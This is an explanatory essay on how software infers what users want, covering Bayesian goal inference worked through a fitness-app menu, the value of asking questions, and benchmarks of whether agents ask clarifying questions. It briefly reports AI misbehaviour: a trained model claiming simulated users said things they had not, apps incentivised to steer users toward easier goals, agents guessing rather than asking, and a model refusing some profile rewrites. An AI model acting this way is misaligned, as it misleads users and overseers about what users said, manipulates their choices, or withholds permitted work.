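Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the approach to almost anything a person does. They treat each action as a choice, and the software needs to know two things about it: which options the person had, and what each option would have led to. For a fitness menu, the options are the goals on the screen, and each leads to a bundle of exercises and settings. The chance that someone with goal g picks label c from menu C is then

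P(c | g, C) = exp(β · v(c, g)) / Σ exp(β · v(c′, g))

where v(c, g) is how well the plan behind label c would serve goal g, and the sum covers every label c′ on the menu. The number β represents how reliably people pick the best option. If two options differ by one point, people choose the better one 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 95% when it is 3.

Bayes' rule then turns the label into a probability for each goal:

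P(g | c, C) = P(c | g, C) · P(g) / Σ P(c | g′, C) · P(g′)

P(g) is the share of people who have goal g before anyone taps anything, and the sum covers every goal g′ on the company's list. The menu C affects the answer because what a choice tells us depends on the alternatives. Jeon and colleagues give the example of telling a robot "Do not go into the water". Standing still would obey the instruction, but anyone who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so. Similarly, most people who mainly want to lose weight would have tapped "Lose weight", so tapping "Get fit" is evidence against that goal.

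The same method can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, so one estimate could use Ruth's tap, her abandoned jumping sessions and her finished stretching sessions. The kind of feedback she gives can also be evidence. If she deletes the app when she could have changed one setting, the problem was probably bigger than that setting.

### The "Get fit" tap, worked through

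Suppose the company knows that newcomers have one of three goals: general fitness, relief from back pain, or training for a race. It has also estimated how often people with each goal tap "Get fit" on the six-option menu. It has two plans, hard running and gentle exercise, and has scored how well each serves each goal.

| Goal | Share of newcomers | Chance of tapping "Get fit" | Share of those who tap it | Value of running | Value of gentle plan |
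|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General fitness | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 8 | 6 |
| Back-pain relief | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.3 | −10 | 5 |
| A race | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the second column by the third gives 0.30, 0.18 and 0.12. These add up to 0.60, the share of all newcomers who tap "Get fit". Dividing each product by 0.60 gives the fourth column's values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

If the app takes the label literally, it assumes that everyone who taps "Get fit" wants general fitness. Running scores 8 for that goal and the gentle plan scores 6, so it chooses running. But across everyone who taps the label, the expected values are

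running: 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × (−10) + 0.2 × 10 = 3

gentle plan: 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.1

The gentle plan is better, although general fitness is still the most likely goal and running is the best plan for it. Running is 2 points better for people who want general fitness and 7 points better for racers, but 15 points worse for people with back pain.

Now suppose the menu also included "Relieve pain", and this cut the chance that someone with back pain taps "Get fit" from 0.45 to 0.05. By the choice formula, about 89% of people with back pain would tap the new option. The chances of tapping "Get fit" stay the same for the other two groups. Among those who still tap it, 68% want general fitness, 5% want pain relief and 27% are training for a race. Running now scores 7.7 and the gentle plan 5.1.

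So the same tap supports different plans depending on which other options were on the screen. A company that uses labels this way has to store the menu with the answer, because "Get fit" may mean something different after a redesign.

The company doesn't need exact estimates. If the other numbers stay the same, the gentle plan is the better choice whenever more than 24% of people with back pain tap "Get fit". The company's estimate of 45% could be far too high without changing the decision.

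Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' cautious planning would choose the gentle plan from either menu, because its worst score is 3, while running's is −10. On the longer menu, this choice lowers the average score by 2.6 points to protect one user in 22. The researchers acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid a giant pot of gold. Asking users an extra question about pain could help more than either plan alone.

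### When the model of the person is wrong

The calculation depends on the company's assumptions about which options Ruth saw, how people choose, and which goals are possible, and any of these assumptions can be wrong.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they haven't noticed the cheaper, larger pack beside them. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

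An app would make this mistake if "Relieve pain" were at the bottom of a list and few people scrolled that far. It would treat people with back pain as if they had seen the option and not chosen it. It would then choose running, estimating its value at 7.7 when the true value was 3.

Freedman and colleagues simulated several versions of this error. The median loss was zero in every version, so the software often chose an equally good plan despite the mistake. But in one version, the software included a better option that the person didn't have and left out some options they did have, and the average loss was about nine times as large as in the next worst version. In that version, the person's choice could look like the worst one available, and the software would infer the opposite of what they wanted. Freedman and colleagues suggest that assuming a long list of options may be safer than assuming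 a short one. That wouldn't help the fitness app, whose mistake was to count an option that people hadn't seen.

The choice formula can also be wrong. It predicts that a new option takes the same fraction of users from every existing one. If the company added "Improve fitness" to the menu, it would probably take most of its users from "Get fit" and hardly any from "Sleep better". People also make systematic mistakes that the formula treats as random. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases, such as looking only a few steps ahead. Software that modeled the bias could still infer their goals reasonably well, but software that modeled their mistakes as random errors did much worse. Whether the software modeled the bias made more difference than which bias the people had.

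Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small bias in the model of a person can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred goal if the bias takes exactly the wrong form. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred goal grows only in proportion to the error in the model. If those assumptions hold for menus, a company that studies how its users choose should get steadily better estimates of their goals.

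Choosing which goals to list may be the hardest part. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the list can include goals that aren't on the menu, and the example above already includes back pain and races. But it leaves out what Ruth wants, which is to walk up hills with a bad knee. Because her goal starts with a probability of zero, it stays at zero under Bayes' rule, however many jumping sessions she abandons.

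On the short menu, the app gives Ruth the gentle plan, and she is lucky that people with bad backs need something similar. On the longer menu, she would still tap "Get fit", because she wants to climb hills, not relieve pain, and the app would give her running. Suppose instead that the company had counted people like Ruth as one newcomer in ten and reduced the other three shares in proportion. Suppose also that they are as likely to tap "Get fit" as people who want general fitness, and that running is worth −10 to them and the gentle plan 6. The gentle plan would then score higher than running on the longer menu too, 5.3 to 4.9.

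Jeon and colleagues warn that software with a bad enough model of the person may infer a worse goal than a designer would have written by hand. This is a good reason to test the model against what users later say, but a weaker reason to go back to taking labels literally. Taking them literally also relies on assumptions about the person, such as that nobody who taps "Get fit" has back pain.

### Are preferences the right thing to look for?

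So far, the calculation has assumed that Ruth has a goal, that the company can score every plan against it, and that the plan with the highest expected score is the right one. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this way of thinking "preferentist" and argue that it fails as a general account of what AI systems should do. They object to four ideas that often go together:

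- people act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences;
- rational agents maximise expected utility;
- an AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences;
- an AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

They argue that preferences come from reasons, and that software needs to know those reasons to deal with anything new. Suppose Ruth prefers the gentle plan to running because she is protecting her knee, and another user prefers it because they hate exercising in public. If the app adds a hard workout on a home exercise bike, both might love it. If it adds gentle stretching in the park, only Ruth would. Their recorded preferences were identical, so they wouldn't have predicted this difference.

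Designers who use scores also assume that people can weigh everything they care about on a single scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may have no preference between the two options and still not consider them equal. Software that assigns each a number will pick one anyway, and may steer the person towards it.

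Preferences also change. If Ruth changes her mind because she has learned something, the software can aim for what she would want if she were well informed. But people also take up new ways of life, or adapt to an addictive product, and then neither the old preferences nor the new ones are better informed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly through using the software. If success is measured only by whether preferences are satisfied, a system that respects what people want scores the same as one that has taught them to want what it offers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a related incentive. An app rewarded for meeting whichever goal Ruth selects does better if it can persuade her to select an easier one.

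According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), the usual ways of training language models on human preferences treat those preferences as uniform and fixed.

Critics disagree about what to use instead. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) points out that real choices can be circular, as when someone prefers the first hotel to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Software that copies such choices also copies the person's mistake and may miss their real interests, so the paper proposes imposing consistency rules. *Position* (2026) argues that even coherent preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction, and that AI should not follow the combined preferences of a population. This second argument matters more for a feed with a billion users than for Ruth's workouts.

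Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant follow the standards of its role. A good assistant doesn't presume to know exactly what someone wants. When the options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It puts people's values ahead of their immediate requests when the two conflict, and it won't help them harm others. Similarly, a good personal trainer asks about injuries before prescribing hard running, even if the client would rather start right away.

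A research brief by IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, summarises the case for preferences, which is that they can be evidence of underlying values and that people's well-being increases as their preferences are satisfied. Defenders of this view can also accept much of the criticism, since software can consider several possible goals, aim for informed preferences, and update its estimates as people change.

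Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that a single score can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to weigh quality against cost or time against comfort. Ruth's hotel booking is such a task, and her workout plan is probably close to one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that an assistant that follows the standards of its role still has to learn each user's preferences. They want everyone affected to negotiate those standards, but in practice a company might define a good trainer in whatever way limits its own liability. Ruth may find that definition harder to contest than a wrong guess about her preferences.

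Inferring preferences seems reasonable for a single workout plan, and the objections are stronger for an assistant that Ruth uses for years. But the two approaches can lead to different choices even for the plan. With the longer menu, the calculation favors running because only one in 22 of the people who tapped "Get fit" has a bad back, while a good trainer would still ask all 22 about their backs.

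## Which questions to ask, and when

The same arithmetic that favoured running can justify the trainer's question about backs. A question is useful if the answer might change what the app does. Its value is the expected score of the best plan with the answer, minus the expected score of the best plan without it:

value of q = Σ P(y | q) · max EU(a | y) − max EU(a)

y is a possible answer, P(y | q) is the chance of getting it, and EU(a | y) is the expected score of plan a once the app has that answer. Each max gives the best plan's expected score, and the sum covers every possible answer. The app should ask only if the value of information outweighs the burden of interrupting the user. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this idea to work by Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966.

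On the short menu, half of the people who tap "Get fit" want general fitness, 30% want relief from back pain and 20% are training for a race. If the app asks nothing, its best choice is the gentle plan, with an expected score of 5.1. If it asks "Do you have back pain?", 30% say yes and get the gentle plan, which scores 5 for them. The others say no and get the running plan, which scores 8.6 for them on average. The expected score is then 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 8.6 = 7.5, so asking the question raises it by 2.4.

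| Question | Plan after "yes" | Plan after "no" | Expected score | Value | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you have back pain? | Gentle | Running | 7.5 | 2.4 | 0.88 |
| Are you training for a race? | Running | Gentle | 6.5 | 1.4 | 0.72 |
| Do you mainly want general fitness? | Running | Gentle | 6.1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The question about general fitness gives the most information because it splits people evenly, but it is the least useful. The app gains most by finding the people who would be hurt by running.

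Once the agent has asked about back pain, asking about races has no value, since running is the best plan for everyone who said no. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives the general rule that an answer has no positive information value if it leaves the agent's beliefs, its authorisation and the value of its later actions unchanged. The rule includes authorisation because agents sometimes ask for permission. Ruth's assistant might already expect her to say yes to "May I pay €85?", but it needs that answer before it can book the room.

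On the longer menu, only one in 22 people who tap "Get fit" has back pain. Asking about it saves that person from a plan that is 15 points worse, so the question is worth about 0.7 points on average per user. That is small for one workout, but if the scores are for a single session and the user will do 40 sessions before September, the question is worth about 27 points. It still takes only a few seconds to answer, so the trainer has good reason to ask everyone who taps "Get fit".

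Ruth's back is fine, so she would say no and get running, because her goal isn't on the company's list. Suppose the company again includes people like her as one newcomer in ten. On the short menu, they make up 12% of those who tap "Get fit". The value of asking about back pain then falls from 2.4 to 0.2, because running is barely the better plan even for those who say no. Asking "Does anything hurt when you exercise?" would be worth 2.1, because it still brings an average gain of 2.4 for the other 88%.

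### Ratings, comparisons and interviews

Most onboarding surveys use simpler methods, such as asking newcomers to rate some films. Schnabel, Ramos and Amershi note in *Who doesn't like dinosaurs?* (2020) that people rate inconsistently. Newcomers may also not have seen the films. For the MindReader dataset, published in 2020, researchers asked 1,174 people to rate actors, genres and other related things as well as films. Most of the recommendation models they tested improved with these extra ratings, and some did as well with them as with film ratings.

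Ratings are a poor way to measure trade-offs. Ruth might give both of her hotels four stars, which doesn't show how much extra she would pay for the ground-floor room. If she is asked to compare them and prefers the Mill House at €85 to the Station Inn at €60, the ground-floor room is worth at least €25 a night more to her. Some systems ask people to compare whole groups of items, such as two rows of films. One answer is then evidence about many films, but it is harder to interpret if Ruth likes half of each row.

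In an adaptive interview, each question depends on the earlier answers. Suppose the better room is worth somewhere between €0 and €80 a night to Ruth. The assistant asks whether she would pay €40 extra. If she says no, it asks about €20, and if she says yes to that, about €30. Each answer halves the range, so four answers narrow it to a span of €5. But if she gets the first answer wrong, all the later questions will be about the wrong half.

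Bayesian selection of questions allows for such mistakes by treating each answer as evidence. It works in four steps:

1. Start with a probability for each set of preferences the user might have, usually based on other people's answers.
2. For every question the system could ask, estimate how likely each answer is and how much it would narrow the possibilities.
3. Ask the question with the largest expected narrowing.
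4. Update the probabilities with Bayes' rule, and repeat until the questions run out.

The expected narrowing is

information gain of q = H(θ) − Σ P(y | q) · H(θ | y)

where θ is the user's preferences and H is the entropy in bits. This is cheaper to calculate than the value of a question because it doesn't involve scoring any plans. It can also pick a worse question. For "Get fit", it would choose the one about general fitness.

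Bose and colleagues use this method to tailor chatbot answers. Their system, CAPE, first learns from complete profiles how preferences go together. In one of their examples, two users ask why someone might walk to work. CAPE asks both whether they want a conversational tone. One strongly does, so CAPE asks that user about humour next, while the other strongly doesn't and gets a question about formal definitions. CAPE finds each user's three main preferences within four questions and predicts preferences it never asked about.

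Bose and colleagues score answers from 0, for a generic answer, to 100, for one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. After five questions, CAPE scored 77 to 87, depending on the subject. A small language model instructed to ask informative questions scored 18 to 31, and one trained to ask them by trial and error scored 55 to 76. But assuming that everyone had average preferences, without asking anything, scored 72 to 82, so the five questions added only four to six points. Choosing them adaptively mattered even less, since six random questions did as well as five chosen ones.

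These users were simulated, so they never got bored or contradicted themselves. When Bose and colleagues made them more talkative, the model trained by trial and error began claiming the users had said things they hadn't, and the simulated users went along with it.

### How much effort is worthwhile

User tests suggest that extra questions can make people less satisfied. In *User Effort vs. Accuracy in Rating-based Elicitation* (2012), Cremonesi, Garzotto and Turrin asked 60 people to rate either five or ten films of their choice. Everyone then received the same five popular films, described as personal recommendations. People who had rated ten films had done more work for the same result, and they were less satisfied overall, although the difference was only weakly significant.

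In a larger experiment, 900 people rated 5, 10 or 20 films and got real recommendations from one of two methods. With both methods, people found the recommendations most relevant after rating ten films. Overall satisfaction was about the same in all three groups. Cremonesi and colleagues conclude that ten ratings are enough.

It is less clear why 20 ratings did worse than ten. In a simulation with Netflix data, the researchers hid a film that a user had given five stars among 1,000 others and checked whether the software put it in its top five. For the more accurate method, the success rate after n ratings was roughly

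0.228 × (1 − e^(−0.1275n))

This gives 11% after five ratings, 16% after ten and 21% after 20, so the recommendations should still have been improving. Perhaps the people who rated 20 films were tired and judged more harshly. They also chose which films to rate, so they may have used up the ones that suited them best.

The choice of questions can matter more than their number. Schnabel and colleagues at Microsoft gave each of 518 people one of four onboarding surveys. The first listed 12 topics to tick, the second had 12 articles and images to rate, and the third was a ten-item personality test. The researchers designed the fourth, TellY, which asks people to tick qualities they like, activities they enjoy, things that inspire them and their current goals, such as "exercise well", "eat better" and "control my weight". Everyone then bookmarked at least three of 12 articles and three of 12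 images, and the researchers tested how well a model could predict these choices from the survey answers.

| Survey | Median time | Effort (1–7) | How informative people thought it was (1–7) | Accuracy of predictions (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 16 seconds | 2.3 | 4.6 | 0.30 |
| Items to rate | 55 seconds | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.30 |
| Personality | 29 seconds | 2.3 | 3.3 | 0.26 |
| TellY | 38 seconds | 2.3 | 3.9 | 0.34 |

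The accuracy score combines precision and recall. TellY made the best predictions and seemed no more tiring than ticking topics, although it took more than twice as long. Without the question about current goals, TellY's score fell to 0.28, so a menu of goals can be useful alongside other information. People wrongly expected the topics and ratings to be more informative than TellY.

TellY probably had an advantage in this test. Schnabel and colleagues took its options from interviews in which 23 people explained why they liked particular articles and images, and the test used the same articles and similar images. A company would need to repeat the interviews with its own content.

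### Language models as interviewers

All these surveys use questions written in advance. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 write the questions during the conversation, a method they call GATE. They give the example of someone who enjoys articles about tennis. An interviewer can ask whether that person follows the professional tour or wants to improve their own serve.

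The study's 388 participants spent five minutes describing their preferences in one of three areas: which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal bread, and what counts as a valid email address. Some answered open-ended questions from GPT-4, some answered its yes-or-no questions, and some judged examples it invented. Others wrote a paragraph about what they wanted or, for the articles, labelled real examples. GPT-4 then predicted each person's judgments on new cases.

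Predictions based on the yes-or-no questions were better than those based on written paragraphs in all three areas, although the difference for stealing bread could be due to chance. People also generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing. For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk but later accepted one that ended in .edu. They had apparently not thought of universities until they saw the example. Each combination of method and area had only 20 to 30 participants, so smaller differences between the question styles mean little.

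GPT-4 chose its questions without calculating what it would learn from them. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) combines GPT-4 with a Bayesian model in a system called OPEN. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter in a news article, such as whether it discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. The Bayesian model then finds the most informative comparison between two pairs of features. GPT-4 puts the comparison into words and adds an example article for each side. The Bayesian model uses the user's choice to update the weight of each feature, then uses the weights to predict which of two real articles the user would prefer.

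About 40 people tried each version. OPEN predicted choices better than GPT-4 did from the same answers, and its comparisons were more useful than those GPT-4 chose by itself. The predictions were significantly worse when people saw the raw lists of features instead of GPT-4's sentences, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused".

Handa and colleagues also asked people to rank the ten features themselves, but these rankings predicted their choices poorly. Someone may correctly rank science above politics without being able to say whether it matters slightly more or five times as much. Software can estimate the size of the difference from comparisons, as with the price of Ruth's ground-floor room.

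OPEN chooses questions to maximise information, so it can't determine whether another question is worth asking. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this with the formula from the start of this section. A language model lists what the user might want and estimates the probability of each possibility. For each candidate question, it generates possible answers and re-estimates the probabilities given each answer. The agent asks the question with the highest value minus cost, and acts when no question's value exceeds its cost.

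Other agents keep asking until their confidence passes a threshold that someone has to choose for each task. If a wrong guess about an animal loses one point and a wrong diagnosis loses ten, 80% confidence may be enough for the animal but too low for the diagnosis. Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, diagnoses, flights and shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Someone still has to set the penalty for asking a question and the value of each outcome, and the method relies on the model's own estimates of what people want.

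How much a question burdens the user also depends on when it arrives. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites studies from the 2000s in which the timing of an interruption affected how well people did their work and how long they took to recover. Ruth's assistant should ask about stairs before it pays for a room, but it doesn't have to call her out of a meeting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that an agent can do other work while it waits for an answer. If several tasks need help from the same person, the agent can also look for the missing information itself and ask only the questions that person alone can answer.

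### Do current models ask when they should?

*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose et al., 2025) tested 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on questions in mathematics, science, medicine and everyday reasoning. Each simulated user had preferences about how the model should explain the answer, such as how much jargon to use. The models were told to find out these preferences and could take up to five turns. They asked 1.4 to 1.5 questions on average.

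The scores use CAPE's scale, on which a generic answer scores 0. The score was negative in 61 of 210 combinations of model and subject, so in those cases the user would have been better off with a generic answer. The table compares the scores of some older models with those of their successors, averaged over the ten subjects.

| Older model | Score | Newer model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | GPT-4.1 | −6 |
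| o1 | 8 | o3 | −5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 11 | Claude Opus 4 | 16 |

Newer models were often, but not always, worse. OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the newest in the test, averaged 20, while its predecessor o3-mini averaged −9. Li and colleagues suspect that heavy training on problems with checkable answers makes models less flexible in how they explain things.

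Models that asked more questions tended to score higher. But when the researchers fixed the number of questions at two, four or eight, asking more made the answers fit people's preferences worse in mathematics and science, and better only in social and everyday reasoning. Personalising also made the answers less accurate, which a user who wants less jargon probably wouldn't want. The models got 65% of the problems right with no user to consider, 62% with the full list of preferences and 60% when they had to ask.

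PrefDisco is about style, where mistakes usually do little harm. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that order deliveries, make local bookings and arrange travel for 56 invented users with more than 2,000 preferences. In some tasks, the right choice depends on circumstances that the agent can't find in the user's history. Ruth might want to walk to a restaurant when her knee is fine and take a taxi when it hurts, so the agent would have to ask how her knee is today. In other tasks, the agent could look up the missing fact, for example in an app or on a website.

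Agents did much worse on these tasks than on ordinary personalised ones. On average, Claude models scored 27 compared with 46, DeepSeek models 28 compared with 44, and GLM models 19 compared with 36. Knowing the user better wouldn't prevent every failure, because even with a correct list of preferences the Claude and DeepSeek models scored only just over 50.

Newer models did better on VitaBench 2.0 overall. With the full history available, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 50% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 47%, and the older DeepSeek-R1 completed 40%. GPT-5 completed 44%, o3 40% and o4-mini 21%. Chen and colleagues averaged the scores for missing circumstances over each family of models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from noticing what was missing. Letting a model reason at length before acting didn't reliably help, and it lowered Kimi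 K2.6's score from 38% to 29%.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separates what an agent can work out from what it has to ask. Its agents operate a simulated iPhone for an invented user, Jordan Avery, whose history contains 3,051 events in 26 apps. One request is to book "my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The history shows which restaurant Jordan means, so asking would waste time. It doesn't show the time or the number of guests, so the agent has to ask for those. A task counts as completed only if every detail is right. All figures in the table are percentages.

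| Model | Tasks completed | Details in the history, correct | Details only the user knew, correct | Details only the user knew, asked about | Requests that were necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 48 | 76 | 51 | 44 | 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39 | 74 | 42 | 26 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | 69 | 40 | 24 | 77 |
| Kimi K3 | 36 | 73 | 39 | 16 | 75 |
| Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next | 32 | 68 | 33 | 26 | 60 |
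| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30 | 68 | 21 | 11 | 71 |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 26 | 62 | 29 | 21 | 71 |

Even Claude Opus 5 asked about fewer than half of the details that only Jordan could supply. The agents operated the phone well, and Opus carried out 92% of the required actions. They got some details right without asking, by guessing or by leaving the app's default in place, even though the researchers had tried to choose values that differed from the defaults. The test included no OpenAI models and no earlier generations, so it can't show whether agents are getting better at asking.

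Agents sometimes failed to ask because they didn't notice there was anything to decide. One agent, told to book a round trip but given no dates, accepted the dates already on the screen. At other times, agents noticed the gap and guessed anyway. Qwen 3.8-27B often mentioned asking in its reasoning, then settled on a guess. Agents asked more than twice as often when something visibly went wrong, such as a favourite option being unavailable.

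Giving the agents more of Jordan's history improved their guesses about habits and reduced needless questions, but it also made them less likely to ask necessary ones. Qwen 3.8-27B asked about 34% of the details only Jordan knew when it had no history, and 21% when it had the full history. A long profile may make an agent too confident that it already has the answer.

Ning and colleagues also tried having the agent look for missing details and ask about them before starting. Claude Sonnet 5 then asked about 85% of the details that only the user knew, up from 26%, and completed 54% of the tasks, up from 39%. But the share of its questions that were necessary fell from 60% to 43%. Qwen 3.8-27B changed in the same direction. Both models completed roughly one more task for every seven or eight extra messages to the user. Those messages are worthwhile if the agent is booking Ruth a nonrefundable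 flight, but they would probably annoy her if it is ordering her lunch.

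## Goals in people's own words, and goals not yet formed

An agent might not have to ask Ruth as many questions if she first told it what she wants in her own words. Instagram already lets her type an interest, but "hill walking" is still a topic label, and it also covers videos about hiking thirty miles a day. A description like "hill walks I could manage with a bad knee" would serve her better.

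### From a sentence to a ranking

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, describe a way for an ordinary recommender to act on a sentence like this. A language model could read the request and judge every item, but a platform with a billion videos would need a billion judgments each time somebody typed something. CTRL-Rec does the slow work in advance:

1. A language model writes requests of the kinds users might make, from "something light for tonight" to lasting rules like "no war films".
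2. Another language model scores how well particular items fit each request.
3. The researchers train a much faster model to reproduce those scores. It turns the request into one list of numbers and the item into another, and combines the two lists to estimate the fit.
4. The system stores every item's numbers. When Ruth types a request, it only has to process her sentence and compare the result with what it has stored.

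The estimated fit then joins the usual predictions of what she will watch and like:

score(u, i, r) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ(u, i) + c · v(u, i, r)

Here r is the request, v is how well item i fits it for user u, and c is the weight given to requests. Suppose a thirty-mile hike scores 0.55 on predicted reactions and a gentle walk scores 0.50. If their fits to Ruth's sentence are 0.2 and 0.9, and c is 0.3, the hike's final score is 0.61 and the walk's is 0.77. Because the comparison is quick, CTRL-Rec can also use it during retrieval, so the walk could be recommended even if the ordinary recommender would never have retrieved it.

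Carroll and colleagues trained the system on 220,000 simulated judgments about films. In practice, they got better results by ranking the films separately on each part of the formula and combining the ranks. In their user study, they gave the request a weight of 0.995. If past behaviour got the remaining 0.005, one place in the request ranking counted as much as 199 places in the predicted engagement ranking. Behaviour could still affect the results, because a film 20,000 places higher on predicted engagement could make up about 100 places on the request.

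In the first test, a simulation, the researchers picked two users at random and tried to make one user's recommendations resemble the other's, first with the best filters for genre and decade, and then with requests that a language model wrote and revised up to three times. The filters closed much of the gap, and the requests closed 30% to 45% of what remained. This shows how closely the controls can match a target list, but the simulated user could see that list, which a real user can't.

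In the second test, 19 users of the film site Letterboxd spent eight minutes using only the filters and eight minutes using both filters and written requests.

| Measure | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to express preferences (1–7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Control over recommendations (1–7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort (1–7) | 3.4 | 3.6 |
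| Recommended films already seen | 15% | 5% |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |

The differences in effort and in films marked "Interested" could easily be due to chance. The participants were film enthusiasts, some of them the researchers' own contacts, and nobody checked whether they later watched and enjoyed the films. But they used the box to ask for things no genre menu covers, such as a film to share with a partner, or something like *Dune* or *Game of Thrones*. One participant wrote a detailed request and then decided to be vaguer, because she didn't want exactly what she had asked for.

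### Editing a written profile

Ruth might also want to correct a stored description of her tastes. *SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such edits have the intended effect. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote a paragraph about each user from 50 films they had rated. The researchers added a sentence asking for more or less of a topic, then had the software rank 100 films, half of which contained that topic. The topics were 19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as "the dog dies".

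The table shows by how many percentage points each edit changed the chance that a film with the topic ranked above a film without it. The number is negative when a request for less of the topic succeeded.

| Topics and ranking method | Asked for more | Asked for less |
|---|---|---|
| All topics, language model | +4.8 | −2.7 |
| All topics, numerical similarity | +6.4 | +4.7 |
| Genres, language model | +11.0 | −6.5 |
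| Content warnings, language model | +3.2 | −1.7 |
| Content warnings, language model told which films contain them | +12.1 | −17.2 |

When the software ranked films by their numerical similarity to the profile, asking for less of something produced more of it. A profile that rejects horror still mentions it, which moves the profile's representation closer to horror films. POPROX avoids this by keeping separate representations for likes and dislikes. CTRL-Rec may avoid it too, since its fast model learned from judgments of requests that included exclusions, but the paper doesn't report a separate test of exclusions.

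The language model usually moved films in the right direction, but not far. Asking it to avoid films where the dog dies changed the chance by only 0.1 points. The last row of the table suggests this was because the model saw only a title and a short description, which seldom mention the dog. Once the researchers labelled the films, requests to avoid upsetting content worked about ten times as well. So a person who badly needs to avoid something may be safer with a checkbox and carefully labelled films than with a free-text box. A larger model would probably know more about famous films, but it would have the same problem with a video posted this morning.

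Rewriting the whole profile worked better than adding a sentence, probably because it removed statements that contradicted the new request. But Zhou and colleagues dropped 53 further content warnings because the model often refused or misunderstood requests to rewrite profiles using them, especially requests for more films about prejudice, graphic imagery or some mental health problems.

Free text can express a combination of wishes that no menu lists. But like a label, it can leave out prices and trade-offs, and it can be unclear about how long a request applies, since "no war films" might mean tonight or for good. The company still decides how much weight a request gets, although Carroll and colleagues suggest that users could set it themselves. CTRL-Rec also scores each film separately, so it can't satisfy a request about the whole list, such as half comedies and half documentaries.

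### When there is nothing to report yet

Free text also assumes that Ruth has something to write. Suppose she needs boots for her holiday and has never bought any. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, use hiking boots to explain how shoppers come to know what they want:

- Ruth knows her size and budget, so the agent can simply ask. Economists call these search features.
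- She might find out whether she likes a high ankle only by looking at some boots. This is an experience feature.
- She can't say how deep a tread she needs until someone explains what the tread is for. This is a credence feature.

This is a practical version of the psychologists' idea that people construct preferences when they need them. In a test of it, 25 people imagined buying a sweater, and all of them asked for examples or an explanation of at least one feature. They could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. The study didn't test whether those preferences led them to sweaters they liked.

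Saracay and colleagues then built a benchmark called CoShop. Each of its 300 simulated shoppers has a target, an item that a real person bought or rated highly. The shopper starts out aware of only a few of their preferences and becomes aware of others when the agent asks, shows or explains the right thing. After up to five turns of conversation, the agent searches the catalogue and recommends five items, and the shopper picks one using only the preferences they have formed by then. The table shows how often the shoppers picked the target.

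| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

Poor searching doesn't explain these scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94% when given the shopper's complete preferences at the start, but 28% when it had to converse with the shopper. GPT-5.2 averaged 57% with shoppers who could answer any question, and 28% with shoppers who sometimes needed examples or explanations.

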